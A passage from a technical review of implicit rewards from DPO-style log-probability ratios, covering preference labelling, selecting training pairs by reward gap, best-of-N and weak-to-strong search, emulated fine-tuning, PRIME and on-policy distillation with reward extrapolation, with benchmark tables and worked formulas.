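Xu and colleagues also tried to make the score reflect particular qualities. Before computing both probabilities, they put guidelines and an example of a good and a bad answer in front of the user's prompt, with separate versions for safety, for code and mathematics, and for difficult chat. They used another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to sort the prompts by subject, and added nothing to ordinary chat prompts.

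This raised the overall *RewardBench* score of the DPO-over-SFT pair from 77.2 to 82.6. Safety rose from 82.4 to 91.0 and reasoning from 73.8 to 88.0, but hard chat fell from 60.5 to 56.8.

Most of the improvement did not depend on matching the criteria to the subject. The sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" alone raised the reasoning score to 87.8. The safety prompt raised the reasoning score to 87.7, and the code and mathematics prompt raised the safety score to 89.9. Xu and colleagues compared versions of the prompts on *RewardBench* itself, so the best figures may be slightly too high.

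Two models were still necessary. When a single model's probability for a response with the safety prompt was divided by its probability without the prompt, accuracy was 82.3% on safety but between 50% and 58% on every other section.

### Training a third model on the labels

For the main training test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the Mistral pair scored them. Xu and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and chose the rejected one at random from the rest, limiting the difference in length between the two. They then trained Llama on these pairs with SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model.

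| Source of labels | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 | 22.3% |
| SFT over base | 23.3% | 21.3% | 1,720 | 23.5% |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9% | 40.1% | 2,008 | 34.6% |
| DPO over SFT, safety prompt | 30.0% | 44.7% | 2,850 | 39.4% |
| DPO over SFT, prompts by subject | 40.7% | 46.1% | 2,229 | 37.4% |
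| ArmoRM (explicit model) | 55.2% | 48.2% | 1,651 | 30.6% |

The first three columns of results are from AlpacaEval 2. There, the plain DPO-over-SFT labels raised the adjusted win rate by 17 points while answers grew by only 6%, and on ArenaHard the answers became slightly shorter. Longer answers therefore can't account for most of the gain. This is good evidence that a log-probability ratio can usefully label another model's text, even when that model is from a different family.

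The extra gain from customized prompts looks more like an effect of length. Compared with the plain ratio, they added 6 points to the raw win rate but less than 1 point to the length-adjusted win rate. Applying the safety prompt to everything produced the best ArenaHard result, but it made answers 50% longer than the starting model's and lowered the adjusted win rate by 10 points relative to the plain ratio. The three models in the table trained on DPO-over-SFT labels also beat the ArmoRM-trained model on ArenaHard, but their answers were longer and their adjusted win rates were at least 14 points lower.

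Neither project controlled for style. AlpacaEval's adjustment corrects for length, but a language-model judge may also favour a certain tone or layout, and the model could have learned to produce it from the labels. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, every version of Llama scored between 8.0 and 8.3, including the one before training.

### Why inaccurate labels can still help

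About 30% of the implicit reward's choices in DICE differed from GPT-4o's, yet the model improved. If 70 of every 100 labels are right and the errors are random, the 30 wrong labels roughly cancel 30 of the right ones, and the other 40 still push the model in the right direction. Errors with a common cause, such as a preference for longer responses, do not cancel, which is why DICE gained so little before the length correction.

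Both projects also made labelling easier. DICE pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and Dr. SoW pairs the highest with a random one, so neither has to rank 16 or 32 similar responses correctly. Labels can therefore be useful if they beat chance on pairs with clear differences.

But those pairs have to resemble the ones in the training set. The SFT-over-base ratio averaged 67% accuracy on *RewardBench*, well above chance, but its labels improved Llama's adjusted win rate by only 0.4 points. Many *RewardBench* pairs contrast a strong model's response with a weak model's, and these differ much more than 32 responses from the same model do.

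### Selecting pairs by their implicit reward gap

Developers can also keep the existing labels and use the implicit reward to decide which pairs to train on. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of open DPO datasets, found that an independent reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories. Filtering could therefore remove many pairs, but researchers disagree about which to keep.

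Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour pairs with a large positive gap, where the preferred response has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from a dataset and used its implicit reward to measure the gap for every pair in that dataset. They then trained new models on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the range. GPT-4 judged the results, without adjusting for length:

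| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest positive gaps | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Gaps near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative gaps | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Combined score | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Pairs with strongly negative gaps did serious harm on all three datasets, so the implicit reward was good at finding bad pairs, even in text written by people or other models. It was less reliable at finding good pairs, since on the Reddit summaries the pairs with the largest gaps were worse than a random selection.

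The combined score uses an explicit reward model alongside the implicit reward. Deng and colleagues convert each scorer's gap into a probability that the label is right, then multiply the odds. Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5. Combining them helps because the two scorers' gaps correlate only weakly. The implicit gaps of 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, by contrast, correlate strongly.

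Length does not appear to explain the benefit on UltraFeedback. When Deng and colleagues trained two Llama-3-8B models on 6,000 pairs, selecting the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps raised both models' length-adjusted win rates by 7 points over random selection.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, on the grounds that DPO makes larger updates on pairs the model has not yet learned to separate. They selected the pairs using a Llama-3 DPO model and its reference, then trained a different model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on them. Across four datasets, the trained model's adjusted win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than after training on random pairs.

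Their argument concerns gaps near zero, but their method ranks gaps by signed value, so the most negative come first. Implicit rewards usually disagree with the labels on far more than 10% of pairs, so the selected tenth probably consists mostly of such pairs. This sharpens the conflict with Deng and colleagues, who found these pairs the most harmful and also used UltraFeedback.

One possible reason is that a negative gap can come from a wrong label, which would teach the model a mistake, or from a correct label on a pair that contains something the scorer hasn't learned yet. Deng and colleagues' scorer had trained on a sample of the same dataset, so its disagreements may have pointed to wrong labels more often. Nobody has compared the two scorers on the same pairs.

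Length explains some of Qi and colleagues' gains. They also trained explicit reward models on a tenth of the Skywork preference dataset. Training on random pairs gave a *RewardBench* score of 71.9, the longest pairs 73.0 and the pairs with the smallest gaps 75.9. Choosing long pairs reproduced more than a quarter of the improvement. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length before computing the gap reduced the score to 74.2. The choice of scorer mattered less, as models from the Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families selected pairs that gave scores of 74.9 and 75.0.

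A third approach selects pairs that an explicit reward model scores further apart than the implicit reward does. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the absolute gap in implicit reward from the absolute gap in explicit reward. A high result means that the explicit model scores the two answers clearly apart, but the language model has not yet learned the difference. The absolute values protect against the explicit model's mistakes. In one pair, the explicit model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the implicit reward put the right answer 5.5 ahead. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, almost seven times the average, which would have made this mislabelled pair a top choice. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, which is below average.

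Part of the disagreement over large and small gaps comes from confusing explicit and implicit rewards. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that training on pairs with small gaps under an explicit reward model worked poorly, and that well-separated pairs usually worked best. A small explicit gap suggests that the two responses are about equally good, whereas a small implicit gap may only show that the tuned model does not yet separate them. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model being trained, so a selection that helps one model may not help another.

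## Using a small model's implicit reward to select and steer other models' outputs

A small model's implicit reward can improve another model's answers without training that other model. The small model can choose the best of several finished answers, or guide a larger model while it is still writing. Guiding requires scoring unfinished text, although the small model learned only from whole answers.

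### Scoring unfinished answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training one usually requires a label for every step, and a common way to get a label is to sample several continuations from that step and count how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, one problem requires 80 extra solutions. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this extra sampling by using a log-ratio trained only on whole solutions. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the part contributed by one step serves as that step's score, which they call an implicit process reward.

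The partial sum has a precise meaning. Suppose the reference model writes the next token. Averaged over its choices, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's is

Σ π_ref(token) · π(token)/π_ref(token) = Σ π(token) = 1

Each token from the reference model therefore multiplies the ratio by 1 on average. Repeating the argument to the end of the answer shows that the ratio for a prefix, the part written so far, equals the average ratio of all the complete answers that the reference model could write from there. In terms of rewards,

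prefix score = β · log(average of exp(r(x, y)/β))

For example, suppose the reference model completes a prefix equally often with an answer scoring 0.1 and one scoring −0.1. The ordinary average is 0, but with β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the prefix score is about 0.066. They prove that the prefix score always lies between the average and the highest reward among the possible completions, and that it moves towards the highest as β shrinks.

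A prefix score is thus an optimistic forecast of the final implicit reward. The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the forecast predicts correctness. It also assumes that the reference model finishes the answer, but a stronger model might recover from a prefix after which the reference model usually fails.

### Choosing among three models' solutions

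Yuan and colleagues trained their scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using eight of that model's own solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They marked each solution right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. One scorer used DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and another used KTO. A third used cross-entropy, which trains the implicit reward to predict whether a single solution is correct.

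The scorers then selected solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Three models wrote the candidates, and each candidate received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 4 candidates and with 64.

| Scorer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Log-probability from untuned Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8, 18.4 | 49.0, 52.2 | 69.6, 71.0 |
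| Implicit, DPO | 18.6, 28.8 | 54.0, 57.0 | 71.8, 72.2 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 18.8, 28.0 | 52.6, 53.0 | 70.6, 67.2 |
| Implicit, KTO | 15.6, 18.6 | 49.6, 50.8 | 72.6, 67.2 |
| Math-Shepherd (step labels) | 17.6, 26.8 | 50.0, 52.8 | 68.6, 68.8 |

The scorers were trained from Llama-3.1-8B on data it generated, so it is the generator closest to them. The 70B model is a larger relative, and Mistral is unrelated. The DPO scorer improved results for all three. With 64 candidates, it tripled Mistral's accuracy, and it beat the untuned model's log-probability by 10.4 points on Mistral's solutions, 4.8 on Llama-3.1-8B's and 1.2 on the 70B model's. What the scorer learned from Llama's solutions therefore carried over to an unrelated model.

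The DPO scorer's advantage over Math-Shepherd, a method that uses step labels, did shrink on other models' text. Yuan and colleagues trained their version of Math-Shepherd on the same data as the DPO scorer. Averaged over 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the DPO scorer led by 4.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.8 on the 70B model and 1.0 on Mistral. We would expect this order if implicit rewards work best on familiar wording. But with 500 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order could be due to chance.

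How well an explicit scorer works can also depend on which model wrote the solutions. A publicly released process reward model trained on Mistral data gave the best result on Mistral's solutions, 30.2% with 64 candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, it reached 50.6%, 6.4 points below the DPO scorer.

The bottom right of the table shows over-optimization. When the number of candidate solutions from the 70B model rose from 4 to 64, accuracy fell by 5.4 points with the KTO scorer and 3.4 points with the cross-entropy scorer. Accuracy also fell with AutoPSV, an explicit process reward model, reaching 62.4% at 64 candidates, slightly worse than with no selection. Overall, the KTO and cross-entropy scorers also did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a scorer. Weighting the votes by the KTO or cross-entropy scores did better than voting alone.

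Dropping the reference model from the DPO scorer made almost no difference, although the same change had sharply lowered the scores of DPO models on *RewardBench*. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by its probabilities removes useful information. This would also explain why selecting by its raw log-probability worked well without further training.

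Training these models to judge made most of them worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of problems by itself before training, but only 25.8% after the DPO training that produced the best scorer. Only KTO improved solving, to 46.6%, though it produced the worst scorer. This supports the view of Razin and colleagues that an implicit reward can be good for judging outputs even if its model generates poor ones.

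### Locating errors within a solution

A whole solution can be selected correctly even if some of its step scores are wrong. Training on whole solutions determines only each solution's total score, and a total of 3 over three steps could come from scores of 1, 1 and 1 or of 4, −2 and 1. The prefix identity would determine the step scores if the reward of every possible solution were known, but training covers only a few of them.

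In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared DPO scorers with Q-RM, an explicit process reward model, using four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They trained the scorers on each model's own solutions, then used them to choose among new solutions by the same model. The DPO scorers came within a point of Q-RM for all four models. The team also tested the scorers on ProcessBench, which measures how well a scorer locates the faulty step in a solution, using solutions laid out differently from the training data. With Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO scorer's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 27.8, against 38.2 for Q-RM. The gap was 2.9 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.8 with Llama-3.2-3B, and there was no gap with Llama-3.2-1B.

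ProcessBench changes both the task and the layout, so the drop can't be attributed to response shift alone. The team's fix shows that the log-ratio itself is not the problem. They kept the log-ratio but trained it at every prefix, so that its average per token predicted whether the solution ended correctly. The F1 score with Qwen3-0.6B rose to 39.1, but best-of-N accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%.

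### Steering one token at a time

A small pair's log-ratio can also change what a large model writes. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced emulated fine-tuning, which chooses each token from the distribution

π_large(token) · π_small,tuned(token)/π_small,untuned(token)

rescaled to add up to 1. If a large untuned model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and tuning halved the small model's probability for the first and doubled it for the second, the new probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.73. The aim is to approximate a tuned version of the large model without training one.

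Mitchell and colleagues used small tuned models and their bases to steer large base models in the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. For example, they steered the 70B Llama-2 base model with the 7B chat model and its base. GPT-4 judged the answers. On average, the steered models achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one. Helpfulness improved less. The log-ratio between a small tuned model and its base reflects everything the model learned after pretraining, which in the Llama-1 and Falcon families was supervised training on conversations. The result is therefore about log-ratios in general more than about learned preferences.

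The method is sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities of unlikely tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, yet both estimates may be mostly noise. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the correction for tokens that the small tuned model finds unlikely. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per response, but stricter ones increased them to about 0.35, so unlikely tokens do not seem to have hurt accuracy much in this test.

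### Searching through a large model's continuations

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model's probabilities alone and use the small pair to choose among pieces of text that the large model has written:

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. For each copy, have the large model write K possible continuations of L tokens.
3. Score each of the W·K partial answers by log(π_tuned/π_untuned), computed over everything written so far.
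4. Keep the W partial answers with the highest scores, and repeat from step 2 until they are complete.
5. Return the complete answer with the highest score.

With W = 1 and continuations long enough to finish the answer, this is ordinary best-of-K sampling. Shorter continuations let the search drop a bad answer early, which makes sense only if a partial score predicts the final one. The prefix identity implies that it does for an ideal tuned model. But in practice the large model writes the rest of the answer, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not achieve the predicted value.

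Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as the small model in their controlled tests. An explicit reward model stood in for human judges, labeling GPT-2's training pairs and grading the results. The tuned and untuned versions of GPT-2 then steered larger models, up to Llama-3-8B, on two tasks. On Reddit summaries, the search beat best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning and came close to tuning the large models directly, even though most of the large models already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2. On writing positive movie reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search where it was applicable. They suggest this is because changing the tone of a review takes only a few different words, while improving a summary requires larger changes.

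The experiments on general requests used two published 7B models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, each paired with the supervised model it came from. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-N used as many candidates as the search considered at once, which was 16 for the 7B and 8B models and 4 for the others.

| Steered model | Alone | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
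|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

The search improved every model by 3 to 5 points with both pairs. The scorers were much weaker than most of the models they steered, with win rates of 13.2% for Zephyr and 9.5% for Tulu. Tuning had raised Tulu's adjusted win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet the difference between its supervised and tuned versions gave the largest gain for Llama-3-70B. Preference tuning can apparently produce a useful implicit reward even when it barely improves the model's own outputs.

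Search alone does not explain the gains. When Zhou and colleagues had each Llama model search for its own most probable answer, without guidance from a pair of small models, win rates changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. Answer length explains a little of the gains, since Tulu's guidance raised Llama-3-70B's raw win rate by 7.6 points and its length-adjusted win rate by 4.7. Emulated fine-tuning with the same pairs left Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate about where it started, at 15.5% and 16.6%. Unlike the base models in the original experiments, that model had already gone through preference training.

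### Models that divide text differently

Emulated fine-tuning multiplies probabilities token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. Llama-3's tokenizer splits text differently from Zephyr's and Tulu's. A word that is one token in Llama-3 might be two in Zephyr, so Zephyr would have no single-token probability to multiply with Llama-3's.

Selection avoids the problem because it scores text. Zhou and colleagues convert the large model's tokens into text and re-encode it with the small pair's tokenizer, so only the two models in the ratio have to share a vocabulary. The calculation doesn't use the large model's probabilities, so the method also works on GPT-3.5, which is available only through an interface that returns text.

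Re-encoding can still introduce small errors in partial scores. A piece of L tokens may end in the middle of what the small models treat as one word. They then score a fragment, and the score changes once the rest of the word arrives. This happens less often with longer pieces, and it does not affect scores for complete answers.

Image generators have a comparable compatibility requirement. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, present AlignGraft, which applies the idea behind emulated fine-tuning to flow models. A flow model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps, each in a direction that the network predicts. AlignGraft adds a correction to the large model's direction at each step:

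v_large + w · (v_small,tuned − v_small,untuned)

The number w sets the strength of the correction. All three models must represent images in the same internal format and add noise in the same way, much as emulated fine-tuning requires a shared vocabulary. Models from the same family usually meet this condition. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction raised the large model's results on every reward Xie and colleagues measured, sometimes above those of the small tuned model. It also worked with FLUX image models and Wan video models. Rewards that depend on fine detail needed a larger w than those based on overall composition.

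### Why a mediocre ranker can select well

Zephyr and Tulu are among the DPO models that did little better than guessing on some ranking tests, yet their scores improved the outputs of far stronger models. Part of the reason is that every candidate comes from a competent model. Picking a candidate at random would still give a typical answer from that model, so any real information in the score improves the result.

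Choosing from many candidates can also improve answers substantially, even when the scorer's ranking accuracy looks poor on a benchmark. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers and their scores both follow bell curves, and that the scorer ranks 60% of random pairs correctly. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.31. The best-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.55 standard deviations better than a typical one, or at about the 71st percentile of the model's answers.

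The candidates also share a writer, so a bias towards one model's phrasing largely cancels, unlike on benchmarks that compare different models.

Finally, selection limits how much an inaccurate score can change the output. Best-of-16 makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely. If the large model writes a nonsensical answer with a high score once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million.

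Searching in pieces loosens this limit because the selection repeats for each piece. The increase can be at most a factor of W·Kⁿ for an answer of n pieces. For a 300-token answer in 30-token pieces, this maximum is about 2,000 with the settings for the 70B models (W and K both 2) and about 4 million with those for the smaller models (both 4). Zhou and colleagues warn that larger searches and shorter pieces may lead to over-optimization. On the summaries, pieces of intermediate length worked best.

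### When the writer trains on the score

Training on the score removes the limit that selection imposes. In a preliminary test, Zhou and colleagues used the GPT-2 pair's score to train two larger models on the movie reviews, and the independent grades rose along with the score. But that task is easy, and the runs provide little evidence about how long such a score stays valid.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that a fixed scorer's implicit rewards do not stay valid during training, so their method, PRIME, updates the scorer in every round. The policy (the model being trained to solve the problems), the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of one supervised model. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The scorer assigns an implicit reward to every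 token, then trains on the same solutions and their right-or-wrong labels. The policy learns from both the token rewards and the checked answers. These scorer updates need no step labels, which would be too expensive to collect in every round.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the updates matter by comparing a scorer frozen before reinforcement learning with scorers that kept learning from the policy's new solutions. They tracked how well each scorer separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. The frozen scorer started out accurate but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the updated scorers improved. Cui and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer is key to the method's success.

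This is the most direct evidence so far that an implicit reward loses validity as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward was trained on. Subtler mistakes by a better policy are an unlikely explanation, because they would be harder for any scorer to detect, so the updated scorers should have done worse too. The comparison cannot show whether the policy's text became unfamiliar to the frozen scorer or the policy learned to exploit that scorer's errors.

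PRIME's overall results are weaker evidence about the implicit reward, because training on checked answers also corrects the policy when the token rewards are wrong. Adding implicit rewards to checked answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved final performance by 6.9% and reached the same level with 2.5 times fewer samples. The benefit was less consistent when Gao and colleagues ran PRIME on other models. Compared with GRPO using only checked answers, PRIME scored 0.7 points higher with Qwen3-0.6B and 0.9 higher with Qwen3-8B, but 0.3 lower with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.6 lower with Llama-3.2-3B.

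Gao and colleagues point to another reason to update a scorer that judges partial answers. The chance that a prefix leads to a correct answer depends on which model completes it, so that chance changes as the policy improves. The trained model may be able to reach a correct answer from a step where the original model could not, but a frozen scorer would keep penalizing that step.

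## Training a student on the ratio between its teacher and a reference model

PRIME had to keep updating its scorer because a frozen one became less accurate as the policy changed. On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own responses, but it scores them with frozen models. The training signal comes from a teacher's log-probabilities for the student's responses. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the student is in effect maximizing an implicit reward. With extra weight on that reward, some students became better than their teachers.

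### Learning from a teacher's log-probabilities

The simplest way to distil a teacher is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. The student then gets no practice at continuing its own text, mistakes included, which is what it must do in use. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch:

1. The student π writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher π_T computes the probability of each token in that response, given the tokens before it.
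3. Each token receives the reward log π_T(token) − log π(token).
4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the reward is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. The total reward per response, averaged over the student's responses, equals −KL(π ‖ π_T). Training therefore pushes this divergence towards zero, where the student matches the teacher. In practice, developers usually credit each token only with its own reward and ignore its effect on the rewards of later tokens.

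### The reward inside distillation

The link to implicit rewards takes one step of algebra. By definition,

KL(π ‖ π_T) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_T(y|x)]

where the average runs over the student's responses. Subtracting and adding log π_ref(y|x), for any reference model, gives

KL(π ‖ π_T) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − average of log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Minimizing the left side is therefore the same as maximizing

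average of log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio as the reward. Distillation is therefore reinforcement learning on an implicit reward, which is computed on text the teacher did not write.

The identity holds for any reference model because log π_ref cancels, so it is not evidence that the ratio measures quality. For the same reason, the choice of reference does not affect ordinary distillation. The choice matters only when the reward and the KL divergence have different weights.

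How unfamiliar the student's text is to the teacher depends on the model the teacher was trained from. If the teacher and student share a starting model, the student's first responses are samples from that model. If the student is a different size or from a different family, its text may be less familiar to the teacher from the start.

### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

Many of these teachers were trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers rather than with DPO. Yang and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several of the model's own solutions to a problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct or its code passed every test, and 0 otherwise. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) also starts from a teacher trained with GRPO and uses the teacher's log-ratio to train a larger student.

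The formula for the implicit reward still applies because it is derived from the KL-regularized objective, not from preference pairs. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) notes, however, that the formula assumes the teacher is the exact optimum of that objective. With rewards of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, an exact optimum would give every correct solution a log-ratio exactly 1/β higher than every incorrect one.

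The guarantee does not apply to the teachers of Yang and colleagues, who set the KL penalty β to zero during GRPO. At the optimum, the gap would then be infinite and a teacher would never write a wrong answer, but their mathematics teacher was right 46% of the time. Its log-ratio measures how much training had changed each response's probability by the time training stopped, which may or may not correspond to whether the response is correct.

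One advantage of GRPO over DPO on a fixed dataset is that the teacher received feedback on its own solutions, so training could correct errors it tended to make. But it received no feedback on solutions it never sampled, and a student may write many of those.

### Giving the reward more weight

Yang and colleagues add a scaling factor λ and maximize

λ · average of log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

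They call this generalized on-policy distillation. The factor λ plays the role of 1/β, and the optimum is

p*(y|x) ∝ π_T(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose a response is a single token, A or B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

| λ | A before rescaling | B before rescaling | Final probabilities |
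|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.8^0.5 · 0.6^0.5 = 0.693 | 0.2^0.5 · 0.4^0.5 = 0.283 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 0.8^1.25 · 0.6^(−0.25) = 0.860 | 0.2^1.25 · 0.4^(−0.25) = 0.168 | 0.84, 0.16 |

When the weight on the reward is below 1, the student ends up between the reference model and the teacher. At 1, it imitates the teacher. Above 1, it moves past the teacher in the direction of the teacher's training, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation.

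### Students that beat their teachers

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, where it answers without first writing out long reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming problems. These copies became the teachers, and the original model was both the student and the reference. Distillation took 50 steps. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

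| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| One teacher, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| One teacher, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Both teachers, λ = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

As λ increased from 0 to 1, the student's accuracy and response length rose steadily to the teacher's level. At 1.25, the student surpassed the teacher, and a single student could surpass both teachers. At 1.5, training could become unstable and results could worsen.

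The students' lead is small, and the mathematics average covers only 120 problems. Stopping the teacher's training too early does not fully explain the lead, since 100 more steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the lead of single-teacher students shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 on mathematics but rose from 0.9 to 1.2 on code. On mathematics, extrapolation may therefore mostly give students gains that the teacher would have made with much more training.

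Smaller students also gained, but they still scored below their much larger teacher. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which scored 59.7 on the mathematics competitions, was the teacher for a 1.7B and a 4B student. The 1.7B student scored 23.1 with ordinary distillation and 25.4 with λ = 1.25, and the 4B student scored 42.6 and 45.3.

### Which reference model to use

With a larger teacher, the reference could be the student's starting model or the teacher's. The two choices differ by a term that has nothing to do with the teacher's training:

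log(π_T/π_student,start) = log(π_T/π_teacher,start) + log(π_teacher,start/π_student,start)

The last term compares two models of different sizes before either has learned the task. Extrapolation amplifies that difference along with the useful part. Yang and colleagues therefore tried using the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning as the reference, which they call reward correction. When they distilled their 4B teachers into a 1.7B student, the correction improved the results of extrapolation on mathematics and code. The correction requires access to that earlier model and extra computation to run it.

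Differences in style make up much of the uncorrected ratio. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a 4B teacher with a 1.7B student on the student's own mathematics solutions. The absolute log-ratio averaged 1.23 on style tokens, such as discourse phrases and formatting, and 0.35 on mathematical tokens. Choosing a reference from the same family does not remove this imbalance, since the ratio between the student and its own pretrained base model was still 4.1 times larger on style tokens than on mathematical ones.

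The results suggest that extrapolation is risky when the teacher comes from a different model family than the student. With Qwen3 teachers and students, extrapolation raised average mathematics scores by 1.3 to 4.3 points over ordinary distillation. With MiMo-7B teaching a Qwen3 student, it lowered the average from 50.7 to 44.4. This comparison covers only one teacher and one student, so the difference in family may not be what caused the drop.

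Another option is to keep the teacher's ratio as the reward but measure the KL divergence from the student's own starting model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this so that a small teacher can improve a stronger student. The optimum is

p*(y|x) ∝ π_student,start(y|x) · (π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(1/α)

where α sets the weight of the KL divergence. With α = 1, this has the same form as emulated fine-tuning, except that the student learns the adjustment instead of needing two extra models whenever it writes.

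### The ratio as the main reward

In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reward each token with the log ratio itself, log π_T(token) − log π_base(token), with no term for the student. The reference is the teacher's pretrained base model, so the ratio reflects the teacher's supervised training as well as its reinforcement learning.

They illustrate the difference with three short, deliberately wrong solutions written by another language model. In one, water cooled below 0°C turns "into steam". The teacher and the student both give that phrase a low probability, but the student's is even lower, so ordinary distillation rewards the mistake. The ratio penalizes it, because the teacher gives the phrase a lower probability than its own base model does. The examples show how a ratio can judge text better than a comparison between teacher and student, but not how often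 this happens, since there are only three and they were chosen as illustrations.

Training on a reward that leaves out the student's probabilities has no natural stopping point. This corresponds to an infinite λ, and the optimum gives all the probability to the token with the highest ratio. Heo and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward over the tokens the student might write from each token's reward, and apply the update only if the ordinary distillation reward has the same sign. When the student matches the teacher, the ordinary reward is zero and the updates stop.

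They compared the method with ordinary distillation and with extrapolation at λ = 1.25, using the same base model as the reference. Some of the average scores were:

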